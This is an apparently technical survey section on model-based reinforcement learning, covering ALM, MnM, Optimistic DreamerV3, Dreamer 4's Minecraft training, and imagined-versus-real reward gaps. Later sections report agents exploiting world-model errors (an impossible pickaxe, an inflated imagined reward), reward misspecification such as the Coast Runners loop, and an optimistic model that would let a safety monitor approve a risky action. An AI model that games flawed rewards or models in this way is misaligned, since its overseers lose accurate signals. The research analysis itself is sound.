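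Sensitivity to moving backgrounds seems to come mainly from the pixel loss, not from joint training. MuDreamer also trains its encoder and dynamics model together, yet it performed much better than DreamerV3 with moving backgrounds. Joint training leads more directly to narrow features, because an encoder trained only on one task's recordings can come to depend on anything that never changes in them. Forgetting is a risk only if the encoder had already learned something useful, and freezing most of it, or all of it as in Dreamer 4, limits that risk.

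None of these losses reliably makes the encoder record something that affects neither the reward nor many pixels, even if a safety monitor would need that information.

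## One objective for encoder, dynamics and policy

Dreamer's separate losses allow objective mismatch, but training every component only to maximize return would reward the dynamics model for predicting falsely good outcomes, such as cups that never tip. *Simplifying Model-Based RL* (Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2022) proposed a shared objective that penalizes such errors. Its agent, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), loses reward when its predicted latent states differ from those the encoder would produce.

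### A lower bound on return

ALM's objective is a lower bound on the return the agent would earn in the real environment. If training raises the bound to 500, the real return must be at least 500. An agent with an imagined return of 500, by contrast, may earn less than that in the real environment.

The bound compares two distributions over trajectories. Under p, the agent acts in the real environment and the encoder computes each latent state from an actual observation. Under q, the dynamics model predicts the latent states. For any positive return R,

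ln E_p[R] ≥ E_q[ ln R + ln p − ln q ]

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards (Jensen's inequality). The left side depends on the real environment, while the right side averages over the model's trajectories. For a rollout of K steps, the right side becomes

L = E_q[ Σ_{t=0}^{K−1} γ^t r̃_t + γ^K ln Q(x_K, a_K) ]

r̃_t = (1−γ) ln r_t + ln e(z_{t+1} | x_{t+1}) − ln m(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)

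Here x is the observation, e the encoder, m the dynamics model and Q the expected return after taking a given action. Ghugare and colleagues call r̃ the augmented reward. It is the logarithm of the ordinary reward, multiplied by 1−γ, plus a correction for the model's errors.

The correction is the log ratio of two probabilities for the same latent state, the one the encoder gives it after receiving the next observation and the one the model gave it beforehand. Suppose the model gives "upright" a probability of 0.9, but the cup tips and the encoder then gives "upright" 0.01. An imagined step with an upright cup gets a correction of ln(0.01/0.9) = −4.5.

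All three networks can reduce this penalty. The dynamics model can predict better, the encoder can produce codes that are easier to predict, and the actor can avoid states where the model is unreliable. Dreamer's world-model loss contains a similar divergence, but Dreamer does not penalize its actor for entering such states.

ALM trains the encoder and dynamics model on short recorded sequences, maximising predicted reward and value minus the divergence between the two. It trains the actor by imagining new actions and passing gradients back through the dynamics model, as the first Dreamer does. An imagined action has no real next observation for the encoder to use in computing the divergence, so a classifier estimates it instead. The classifier, reward head and Q-function each have their own loss.

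The main experiments use K = 3. A longer rollout loosens the bound but makes the agent less dependent on its learned Q-function.

### Results and ablations

Ghugare and colleagues tested ALM on simulated walking and running tasks, using joint readings instead of images. After 200,000 environment steps, it had the highest average score on all five tasks except Hopper.

| Task | ALM | Best earlier method in the comparison |
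|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (simplified) | 5306 ± 437 | 1470 ± 794 |
| Ant (simplified) | 4887 ± 1027 | 4473 ± 893 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,789 ± 366 | 9220 ± 1431 |
| Walker | 3006 ± 1183 | 878 ± 1533 |

The lead on Ant is well within the spread between runs, but the lead on Humanoid is large. ALM needed about as little data as MBPO and REDQ, which train several copies of a network to limit errors, and took about a sixth of their computing time.

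These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the shared objective, because the agents also differ in architecture and exploration. A more direct test kept ALM's policy objective but trained the encoder and dynamics model to maximise likelihood, which worsened performance.

The ablations suggest that consistency between model and encoder matters most. Without the divergence term, the encoder gave different observations the same code, and the model's predictions went wrong after two steps. With the term, they stayed accurate for about 20 steps. Removing the classifier's correction from the actor's objective made learning less stable, especially on Ant and Walker. Removing the value term from the encoder's objective had little effect. The results support training the encoder to be predictable but are weak evidence for training it to increase return.

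The agent that achieved these scores also lacks the guarantee. Ghugare and colleagues weighted the actor's correction by 0.1 instead of 1, which slightly improved results, and used the reward instead of its logarithm. They argue that dropping the logarithm is nearly equivalent to rescaling the correction, but acknowledge that the resulting objective may not be a lower bound.

### Why the best model is optimistic

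The best model under this bound is not the accurate one, even though the correction penalises wrong predictions. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues showed this in *Mismatched No More* (2021), which describes MnM, an earlier method that trains a dynamics model and policy on the same kind of bound, without an encoder.

Let p(τ) be the real probability of a trajectory τ, R(τ) its return and q(τ) the probability the model gives it. The bound is

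L(q) = Σ_τ q(τ) [ ln R(τ) + ln p(τ) − ln q(τ) ]

Let Z = Σ_τ p(τ)R(τ), the real expected return, and define

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Z

The values of q* are positive and add up to 1, so q* is a probability distribution. Replacing p(τ)R(τ) with Z q*(τ) gives

L(q) = Σ_τ q(τ) ln( Z q*(τ) / q(τ) ) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q*)

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. The best model is therefore q*, which gives each trajectory its real probability multiplied by its return. With this model, the bound equals the logarithm of the real expected return.

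Eysenbach and colleagues proved this exact result for long trajectories, using a more complicated bound that also learns the discount. The best model under that bound may need to depend on the whole history, and they had no algorithm for training it. A one-step gamble avoids these complications.

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Its true mean is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

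| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Payment R | 10 | 1 |
| Real probability p | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| p × R | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Optimal model q* = pR/1.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ln R | 2.30 | 0 |
| Correction ln(p/q*) | −1.66 | 0.64 |
| ln R plus correction | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The optimal model predicts a win with probability 0.526. With the plain reward, the gamble appears to be worth 0.526 × 10 + 0.474 × 1 = 5.7, three times its real value of 1.9. With the augmented reward, both outcomes score 0.64, which is ln 1.9, so the bound gives the correct value.

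The error can change a decision. If the alternative is a certain payment of 3, an agent using the optimistic model with the plain reward takes the gamble, while an agent using the augmented reward takes the 3.

In general, the expected plain reward under q* equals the true mean return plus the variance of the return divided by that mean. If the environment and policy are both deterministic, the return has no variance and the optimal model is accurate. The model overestimates the return more when the outcome depends more on chance.

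### The correction in practice

The agent doesn't know the real probabilities p, so it can't compute ln(p/q) directly. MnM trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's. If the classifier gives a transition a probability C of being real, MnM estimates the correction as ln(C/(1−C)).

For a win in the gamble, a perfect classifier would output 0.1/(0.1 + 0.526) = 0.16, which gives the right correction of −1.66. A classifier that couldn't distinguish real outcomes from predicted ones would always output 0.5, which gives a correction of 0. The gamble's estimated value would rise to 3.4, so the agent would choose it over the certain 3. The guarantee therefore depends on the classifier, which is also a learned network and can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

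The correction works when it is accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues built a grid world with obstacles and a deliberately coarse model that couldn't represent them properly. They computed the correction from the known real dynamics and also limited its accuracy. The agent reached the goal with the correction but tried to go through a wall without it.

In robot-control tasks, however, the correction hurt performance. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that it penalises the policy for visiting states the model predicts badly, which are often the ones worth exploring. They therefore removed the correction from the policy's reward but kept training the model to favour high-value states. The resulting method combines an optimistic model with the plain reward, as in the estimate of 5.7.

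The modified agent still roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four tasks with a robot hand. In a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were more accurate and stable than MBPO's. Optimism did not lead to runaway overestimation there, perhaps because the classifier still restrained the model while the model was being trained and each imagined rollout lasted only one step. Longer rollouts reduced performance on that task.

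The model's predictions showed an optimistic bias. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the predicted puck moved towards the gripper before the gripper touched it. In a running task, the robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping in the model's predictions than it was in the simulator. Both simulators are deterministic, so the theory predicts accurate models. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that a network too small to capture the dynamics treats some of them as random, which allows its predictions to be optimistic.

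### Optimism added to DreamerV3

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, introduced this bias deliberately to help DreamerV3 explore, because the actor rarely tries actions that the model underrates. In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed choosing a model that fits the data but also promises a high return. Kumar is a co-author of the 2026 work, which adapts the idea to neural networks by adding a loss:

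L_opt = −α Σ_ℓ A_ℓ ln p(z_{ℓ+1} | h_{ℓ+1}) − η Σ_ℓ H( p(z_{ℓ+1} | h_{ℓ+1}) )

The sums run over the steps of an imagined rollout. A is the normalised advantage, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction. The formula is the actor's loss with the next latent state in place of the action. If a rollout has a higher return than the critic estimated, the update makes its predicted states more likely. The entropy term keeps the model's predicted distribution from becoming too narrow.

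This lets imagined return change the dynamics model, which Dreamer normally prevents. Optimistic DreamerV3 also has no correction term in its reward. Only the usual losses on recorded data and the small weight α = 0.0001 limit the bias.

Mete and colleagues tested the agent on 26 Atari games and two sets of simulated control tasks, with ten training runs per task. On the control tasks, the gains were clearest where rewards are rare.

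| Task | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, joint readings | 8 | 35 |
| Acrobot Swingup Sparse, images | 14 | 39 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, joint readings | 664 | 747 |
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse, images | 752 | 796 |
| Private Eye (Atari) | 894 | 1676 |
| Freeway (Atari) | 0 | 0 |
| Krull (Atari) | 8320 | 16,816 |
| Up N Down (Atari) | 24,954 | 91,717 |

The maximum score on the control tasks is 1,000, so both agents still failed at Acrobot. In Private Eye, both agents had a median score of 100, so the higher average came from a minority of good results. In a longer test of 40 million samples, the optimistic agent scored nearly twice as much in Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game that is hard to explore, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with less data.

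Across the Atari games, the mean score rose from 97% to 153% of human performance, but the 24 games other than Krull and Up N Down together contributed less than two percentage points of that increase. The improvement in Up N Down was broad, with the median rising from 14,185 to 51,325. In Krull, the average over the middle half of the scores fell from 8,737 to 7,213, so a few very high scores produced the gain. The optimistic agent had a higher mean in 14 games, a lower one in 11 and the same in one. The method appears to help with some exploration problems, but the overall mean makes the benefit look more general than it is.

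The amount of optimism also matters. With α = 0.1, the agent performed poorly on the sparse Cartpole task. The theory for small problems requires α to shrink towards zero, but not too quickly, so that the model eventually becomes accurate. Mete and colleagues kept α constant, but concede that this is probably too simple to get the most from exploration and suggest adapting it during training. They have not yet proved that the neural-network version converges to a good policy.

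### Exploration aid and safety hazard

An optimistic model can be useful even for estimating returns. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that draws trajectories from a learned model and weights each return by p/q. This estimate is least noisy when the model is again proportional to p(τ)R(τ). In the gamble, a win counts as 0.19 × 10 and a loss as 1.9 × 1, so every draw gives exactly 1.9. This requires exact weights, but the method estimates them with a classifier.

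Without a correction, the same bias encourages reckless choices. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, examines agents that assume they will succeed and infer what must happen along the way. When outcomes are random, such an agent values an action at

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[ exp V(s′) ]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is unlikely. If the gamble's payments are the values of the next states, the formula gives 7.7 instead of 1.9. Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let the inference change only the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends the same remedy and explains the mistake as an agent implicitly assuming that it can influence the dynamics.

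Some of this optimistic bias is acceptable during exploration, because trying an action that the model overrates produces the data that corrects the model. The bias has the most influence where there is little recorded data to correct it, which is also where exploration is most valuable.

A safety monitor needs accurate predictions in those places. Suppose a fast push delivers the cup 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and tips it 10% of the time, for a reward of 0.1. Under the optimal optimistic model, the risk of tipping is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. A monitor that uses this model and blocks any push with a predicted risk above 5% would allow this one.

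Even a perfect correction to the reward wouldn't help the monitor, because it uses the model's predicted probability of tipping, not the actor's reward. The monitor would have to reweight that probability with the classifier's estimate of p/q, and a classifier trained on few spills may estimate this ratio inaccurately. A second dynamics model, trained only to predict, would avoid this bias but could still make ordinary prediction errors.

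The experiments with ALM, MnM and Optimistic DreamerV3 measured returns but did not test whether a monitor could rely on the models, so we don't know how large the danger is in a trained agent. It may be small for familiar actions when α = 0.0001. For Dreamer 4, by contrast, Hafner and colleagues excluded recordings selected for success from the dynamics loss to avoid optimistic predictions.

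## Dreamer 4: a return to staged training

Dreamer 4 no longer trains the encoder and dynamics model jointly, as every agent since PlaNet had done. Like World Models, it trains an encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the dynamics model on the encoder's codes. It also learns entirely from recordings, so its actor never collects data that could correct the model.

Hafner and colleagues wanted a model that could learn from much more varied data. They used 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that OpenAI had collected from contractors for VPT. Much of it has little to do with diamonds, since players also built houses or wandered about. Hafner said on the podcast TalkRL that DreamerV3's model couldn't handle data this diverse. When a player turns around, there may be a river or a mountain behind them, and thousands of details in the new view have to fit together, but DreamerV3's predictor draws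 each categorical variable independently, which suits simpler scenes.

### Three phases

The encoder is part of a tokenizer, which also includes a decoder. The encoder compresses each frame of 360 by 640 pixels into a code of 8,192 numbers between −1 and 1, about one for every 84 numbers in the image. During training, Hafner and colleagues hide a random share of each frame, up to 90%, and the tokenizer has to reconstruct the whole frame. Its loss has no term for how predictable the codes are.

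Dreamer 4 then freezes the tokenizer and trains a transformer to predict the next frame's code from earlier codes and actions. A transformer represents each piece of its input as a vector, called a token, and combines information from different tokens through an operation called attention. This one has 1.6 billion weights and can use up to 192 past frames. The first phase consists of training the tokenizer and then this transformer.

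The second phase turns the model into an agent. Hafner and colleagues add agent tokens that specify which of 20 tasks to pursue, such as mining iron ore. A policy head uses the transformer's output at these tokens to predict the player's actions up to eight steps ahead, and a reward head does the same for rewards. Training the policy head to copy the player's actions is called behavioural cloning. The rewards come from events logged in the recordings, such as crafting a tool.

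In the third phase, the policy head practises on imagined rollouts and a new value head acts as the critic. Everything else stays frozen.

| Phase | What learns | What stays frozen | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first part | Tokenizer | – | Partly hidden frames |
| 1, second part | Transformer | Tokenizer | Codes of the next frames |
| 2 | Transformer, policy head, reward head | Tokenizer | Next codes, players' actions, recorded rewards |
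| 3 | Policy head, value head | Tokenizer, transformer, reward head | Imagined return |

In the second phase, a policy loss updates the dynamics model, unlike in earlier Dreamers. But this loss only rewards matching recorded actions, so predicting success that never happened does not reduce it.

### Four passes per frame

The transformer generates each code by diffusion, which means starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, it receives a mixture of noise z_0 and a clean code z_1:

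z_τ = (1 − τ) z_0 + τ z_1

The signal level τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean code. To generate a frame, an ordinary diffusion model guesses the clean code, moves a small step towards it, and guesses again. This typically takes 64 or more steps, each a full pass through the network. With 64 steps, Hafner and colleagues' starting model produced 0.8 frames per second on one graphics processor, while the game runs at 20.

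Simply taking bigger steps doesn't work. Suppose the code is a single number, +1 if a monster is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, with equal probability. Given pure noise, the network's best guess is the average, 0. A single full step therefore lands on 0, which matches neither picture. With small steps, a sample that starts at 0.3 first moves slightly towards 0 but stays positive. Once a little of the noise is gone, a positive value is more likely to come from +1 than from −1, so the network's next guesses lean towards +1 and the sample ends there.

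A shortcut model learns where many small steps would lead. It receives the step size as an extra input and learns the smallest steps from data. For a step twice as long, its training target is the point it would reach in two of the shorter steps. Repeated doubling trains it to jump from 0.3 to +1 in one step. Dreamer 4 uses steps of size 1/4, so it needs four passes per frame.

Hafner and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when generated videos are statistically closer to real ones. Cutting the starting model from 64 passes to four raised the distance from 306 to 875, and shortcut training brought it back down to 329.

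The full method is called shortcut forcing. The "forcing" part gives each frame in a training video its own noise level, so the model learns to denoise a new frame using nearly clean earlier ones. The model can then generate one frame at a time, and the actor can respond to each.

Changes to the transformer provided the rest of the speedup. For example, only one layer in four combines information across time, while the others work within a single frame. The model runs at 21 frames per second. Hafner estimated on TalkRL that it is still about 40 times slower than DreamerV3's model, which he recommends for simpler tasks.

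### Why predict the clean code

Each generated frame becomes an input for the next, so small errors can build up. Many diffusion models predict the direction from noise to data, v = z_1 − z_0. This requires the network to carry the exact noise pattern through all its layers, and any mistake in reproducing it ends up in the frame. Dreamer 4 instead predicts the clean code z_1, and can then compute the direction from z_1 and the noisy input.

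Changing the output alone hardly helped, lowering the distance from 329 to 326. Measuring the loss on the clean code as well lowered it to 151. The two ways of measuring the error are related by

‖ẑ_1 − z_1‖² = (1 − τ)² ‖v̂ − v‖²

At τ = 0.9, the direction loss therefore counts the same error in the clean code 100 times as heavily. That probably makes the network use capacity to remove the last traces of noise. Hafner and colleagues also gave less weight to very noisy inputs, which offer little to learn from, and the distance fell to 102. Later changes, including more tokens per frame, reduced it to 57.

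Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the past frames when generating, so that small flaws in them resemble what the model handled in training. Hafner said he had played inside the model for 20 minutes. The picture sometimes blurred when many objects moved at once, but recovered within seconds. This is good evidence that the images stay plausible, but the model can produce plausible images and still get the game's rules wrong.

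### Protecting the model from the agent

Agent tokens can attend to all other tokens, but no other token can attend to them. Without this restriction, the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine diamonds, and predict them whatever the agent did. With it, the task can affect predicted frames only through the agent's actions.

The choice of training data provides another safeguard. In the second phase, half of the sequences are drawn at random from the recordings and half show a player completing one of the tasks. The cloning loss uses only the successful half, while the dynamics loss uses only the random half, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose 20% of fast pushes tip the robot's cup across all recordings, but none do in the sequences selected for success. A dynamics model trained on equal numbers of fast pushes from each half would predict a tip only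 10% of the time.

Freezing the transformer in the third phase prevents the imagined return from changing its predictions. In a footnote, Hafner and colleagues report that finetuning the whole transformer at this stage helps slightly but takes more compute, though they give no figures for the improvement. Finetuning also requires keeping the losses for dynamics, rewards and the cloned policy, because the shared weights would otherwise lose those functions. This finetuning is the closest Dreamer 4 comes to single-objective training.

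To make the model's remaining errors harder to exploit, Hafner and colleagues keep the policy close to the cloned one. Its loss is

L = −(α/|D⁺|) Σ_{D⁺} ln π(a|s) + ((1−α)/|D⁻|) Σ_{D⁻} ln π(a|s) + (β/N) Σ KL( π ‖ π_prior )

N is the total number of imagined states. D⁺ contains the states where the advantage was zero or positive, and D⁻ contains the rest. The first two terms make actions in D⁺ more likely and actions in D⁻ less likely. With α = 0.5, both sets have equal influence. The last term, with β = 0.3, penalises the policy for differing from π_prior, a frozen copy of the cloned policy.

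Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage. In the earlier example, a false reward raised the advantage of a push from 0.037 to 0.934, but Dreamer 4 would treat both values the same. A false reward can still do harm by turning a negative advantage positive.

The penalty grows as the policy moves towards actions people rarely took. If the policy chooses an action half the time, the divergence is 1.6 nats when the cloned policy chooses it 1% of the time, and 3.9 nats when the cloned policy chooses it 0.01% of the time. If π and π_prior were swapped, the divergence would rise only from 0.64 to 0.69 nats.

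Even so, Hafner described on TalkRL how the agent learned to craft impossible tools in imagination. Minecraft players make a pickaxe from two sticks and three blocks of a suitable material, such as stone. The agent tried types of rock that don't work in the real game, and the model produced a pickaxe anyway. No player in the recordings had tried this, so the model had no examples of it failing.

### Diamonds from recordings

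Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. Each episode began in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agents saw only the screen and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

| % of episodes with the item | Stick | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch | 95.0 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
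| Cloning with Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 before imagination | 98.9 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The VPT agent in the table learned by behavioural cloning on 270,000 hours of web video, which its designers had labelled with predicted actions. Gemma 3 is a general vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues finetuned to copy the players.

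Most of the improvement over cloning from scratch came before any practice in imagination. Using the world model's representations raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%. Some of that gain may come from extra data, because the world model had trained on all the recordings, while the agent cloned from scratch had trained only on the relevant ones. Practice in imagination then raised the rate to 29%. It barely changed the success rate for stone pickaxes, but cut the average time to make one from 8.9 minutes to 6.7.

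The diamond result is based on seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%. The agent also had help with planning, because during the test it received a fixed list of 25 instructions, starting with mining ten logs and ending with mining diamonds. DreamerV3's rate of 0.4% isn't comparable, because DreamerV3 trained in the real game with simplified crafting.

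Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model without the agent. A person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14. That compares with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, and none in another called Lucid. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model quickly filled in large structures the player hadn't built. People playing freely make choices that aren't in the recordings, so having a person play inside a model is a useful test of whether it follows actions.

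Dreamer 4's model still has obvious faults. Its context covers only 9.6 seconds. Hafner said that if a player spends half a minute in a house, the landscape outside may look different when they leave. The policy reads from the same transformer, so it has the same short memory. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. An early tokenizer compressed the image so much that it turned eight planks into seven, an error fixed by giving it more tokens.

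### What staging made possible

The tokenizer needs no actions or rewards, so it can learn from any video. The dynamics model needs some actions, but far fewer than the dataset contains. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video while hiding most of the action labels. They scored prediction accuracy on a scale where 0% matches a model trained without actions and 100% matches one trained with all of them.

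| Video with action labels | Score by pixel error (PSNR) | Score by image structure (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only Minecraft's normal world, tested in its other two worlds | 76% | 80% |

In the last test, the model was trained on video, but no actions, from the other two worlds, which have different landscapes and materials. Without that video, its predictions there were poor. The test makes it more plausible that robots could learn from web videos of people. But the agent that found diamonds used all the action labels, as well as logged events for its rewards, so its success doesn't show that a few labels are enough to train a policy.

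Learning offline also avoids running a half-trained policy on a real machine. Hafner said that a humanoid robot controlled by such a policy would fall and break. The earlier DayDreamer involved some of that risk. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, it kept updating its model and policy on physical robots while they collected new experience.

### The cost of never going back

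An offline agent can't discover that its impossible pickaxe fails. More practice in imagination doesn't help, because the same wrong prediction leads to a reward every time. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for the Reinforce estimator. Averaging over more rollouts removes random noise in predicted rewards, but not the effect of a systematic error on the gradient.

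In experiments they left out of the paper, Hafner and his team ran the trained agent in the game, finetuned the model on the new recordings, and trained the policy a little more. Hafner said on TalkRL that this helped, and that after a few rounds the model was robust enough that they could use a much weaker penalty for departing from the cloned policy. He gave no figures, but his account fits what PlaNet showed about collecting new data.

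Freezing the tokenizer causes a separate problem when the agent encounters something new. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million weights on 200 simulated control tasks, largely following Dreamer 4's recipe. Its tokenizer reconstructed images at 38 decibels on familiar tasks but only 17 on ten unfamiliar ones, which means the squared error was roughly 100 times larger on the unfamiliar tasks.

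Hansen and Wang then collected 50 recordings of random actions for each unfamiliar task. When they trained only the dynamics model on these recordings, its predicted videos were 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, because the model couldn't make up for what the tokenizer's frozen encoder had lost. Finetuning the tokenizer as well made the predictions 2.7 decibels better than repeating the frame.

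The two parts don't have to share a loss, since Hansen and Wang updated them separately. Hafner and colleagues tried sending gradients from action and reward predictions into the tokenizer. Hafner said it worked, but the gain in Minecraft was too small to justify the added complexity. He still expects designers to train all the parts end to end eventually, because a frozen tokenizer is practical in the short term but wastes capacity.

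### Replications and successors

Hafner said that he would probably not be able to release Dreamer 4's code, so others have had to rebuild it. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a company blog post from July, describes an open version of the tokenizer and a dynamics model with 1.6 billion weights. Its developers also predict clean codes, but unlike Hafner and colleagues, they measure the loss on the direction. They had not yet released the cloning and reinforcement learning stages. *Dreamer-MC* is another open version of the Minecraft world model. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* includes every phase, but its published networks are only for the simple Cup Catch task. None of the three reproduces the diamond result.

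Newer agents combine joint and staged training in different ways. For Atari Boxing, *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) follows a recipe close to Dreamer 4's. It trains prediction heads on frozen features, and trains the actor first by behaviour cloning and then in imagination. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead begins by training an actor, world model and critic together for robot hands. Removing either the world-model or the critic loss from this stage made the policy worse, which supports using several losses to train the same features.

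Liu and colleagues then add the interaction with the environment that Dreamer 4 lacks. The robot runs the actor 50 times per task, and they update the world model and critic on the successes and failures. After this update, they freeze the world model and improve the actor in imagination, with a penalty that keeps it close to expert actions. Average success on eight simulated tasks rose from 65.5% to 67.8%. Most of the gain came from the three two-handed tasks, where success rose from 47.8% to 52.9%. Two competing policies varied by 3 to 6 points between repeated tests, so the evidence that imagination helped is weak.

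World-VLA-Loop goes further and trains the world model on the improved policy's own attempts. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the improved policy visits.

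## DreamerV3 on a sparse-reward maze: reward that exists only in imagination

Dreamer's actor maximises the rewards that the reward head predicts, not the real ones, so it will also pursue a reward that the reward head predicts by mistake.

Some agents replace the reward entirely. In *Dream to Remember*, the robot arm's imagined reward is 1 at every step where a frozen classifier labels the task as solved. The classifier learned from demonstrations, with states after the task's completion as positive examples and a sample of the other states as negatives. Its training data therefore probably included few failed attempts like those an actor makes while learning. The same researchers chose not to train a policy inside a second world model, A2World, because they considered it too inaccurate.

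### Four errors that look alike

If the robot with the cup earns a high return in imagination but still behaves badly, there are four possible causes, and they need different repairs.

The true reward may be badly specified. If the designers reward the robot for getting the cup to the mark but forget to penalize spills, it can learn a fast push that spills half the water, even if all its predictions are correct. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent collected points by driving in circles while on fire, when its designers wanted it to follow the course.

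The reward head may be wrong. The cup stops a centimetre short of the mark, and the reward head predicts 1 anyway.

The dynamics model may predict that a hard shove leaves the cup upright on the mark, when a real cup would tip over. The reward head correctly gives the predicted state a reward of 1, but the robot never reaches that state. The vanishing fireballs in World Models were an error of this type.

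Finally, the policy may have learned the wrong goal. If the mark was always at the right-hand edge of the table during training, pushing every cup to the right earned full reward. When somebody moves the mark, the robot still pushes to the right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

| What is wrong | Return in the model | Return in the training environment | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
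| True reward | High | High | Watch what the agent does |
| Reward head | High | Low | Compare predicted and real rewards for the same observations |
| Dynamics model | High | Low | Compare predicted and real states after the same actions |
| Learned goal | High | High | Change the situation |

Errors in the reward head and the dynamics model are easy to confuse because both produce imagined reward that the agent never receives. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) proposed measuring their joint effect by running a rollout in the model alongside one in the environment and comparing the rewards. When the dynamics were flawed, planning could fail catastrophically even with a reward function that was perfect on real states. Training the reward function to predict the correct reward from the model's incorrect states improved performance significantly.

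### Fifty times the real reward

Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, measured how much imagined and real rewards can differ in DreamerV3. In the AntMaze task, a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Khassanov trained the agent in five runs of 500,000 steps and recorded the average reward in imagined rollouts, the average reward in the replay buffer, and the divergence between the dynamics model's predictions and the encoder's output.

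| Steps | Imagined reward | Replay reward | Ratio | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | – | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

Khassanov's main result is that imagined reward reached about 50 times the real reward. But the ratio was already 50 after 100,000 steps, and only the absolute gap grew afterwards, from 0.098 to 1.47.

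Some gap is normal even in an agent that is learning well, because the replay buffer holds older attempts, while imagined rollouts use the latest actor, which should do better. The return in real test episodes is more informative. It stayed below 0.05, so the actor was improving at something other than reaching the goal.

It's less clear which part of the model caused the gap. Real experience should correct the reward head wherever the robot can go, yet the gap kept growing. The real robot may have been unable to reach the imagined states, which would make this partly a dynamics error. Khassanov's measurements don't separate reward errors from dynamics errors.

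### Is sparse reward to blame?

On a version of the maze with dense rewards, which give the agent feedback throughout the episode, the gap stayed below 0.05. Khassanov concludes that sparse reward is the root cause. The comparison shows that dense feedback can prevent the problem, but sparse reward alone doesn't produce it. *AirDreamer* (2026) trained a drone to navigate with two sparse rewards at the end of an episode and three small shaping terms, and the reward for reaching the goal spread backwards through imagined rollouts as intended. Mete and colleagues biased the model in Optimistic DreamerV3 towards high returns, and the agent did better on several sparse tasks. These agents had enough real success to learn from, which the AntMaze agent apparently lacked.

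Sparse rewards can also cause the opposite error, where the reward model misses a real reward. *DreamSmooth* (2023) found that this happens often. In Crafter, a survival game with 24 sources of sparse reward, the model failed to predict most of them. The paper suggests that the squared-error loss is the reason. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 10 and the model predicts it at step 11, it is off by 1 at both steps, for a total loss of 2. Predicting no reward at all gives a loss of only 1. DreamerV3's classification loss penalizes these errors differently, but the exact moment of a reward is still hard to predict from images, for instance when a block first touches the bottom of a bin.

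Dense rewards bring back the risk of bad specification. For example, a reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal can lead a robot into a dead end. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using dense rewards to learn the dynamics of driving, but training the final policy only on sparse rewards for completing the task. Success at overtaking on unfamiliar routes rose by a factor of up to 27.

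### A doubtful early warning

Khassanov reports that a falling divergence predicts the gap about 50,000 steps in advance, with a correlation of −0.91. This would be useful because the divergence can be measured during training without test episodes. But the divergence fell steadily in these runs while the gap rose steadily, and any two quantities with such trends correlate strongly. The six averages in the table give −0.86 even with no time lag. The divergence should also fall when a model gets better at predicting a regular environment, so a warning based on it could also trigger in successful runs.

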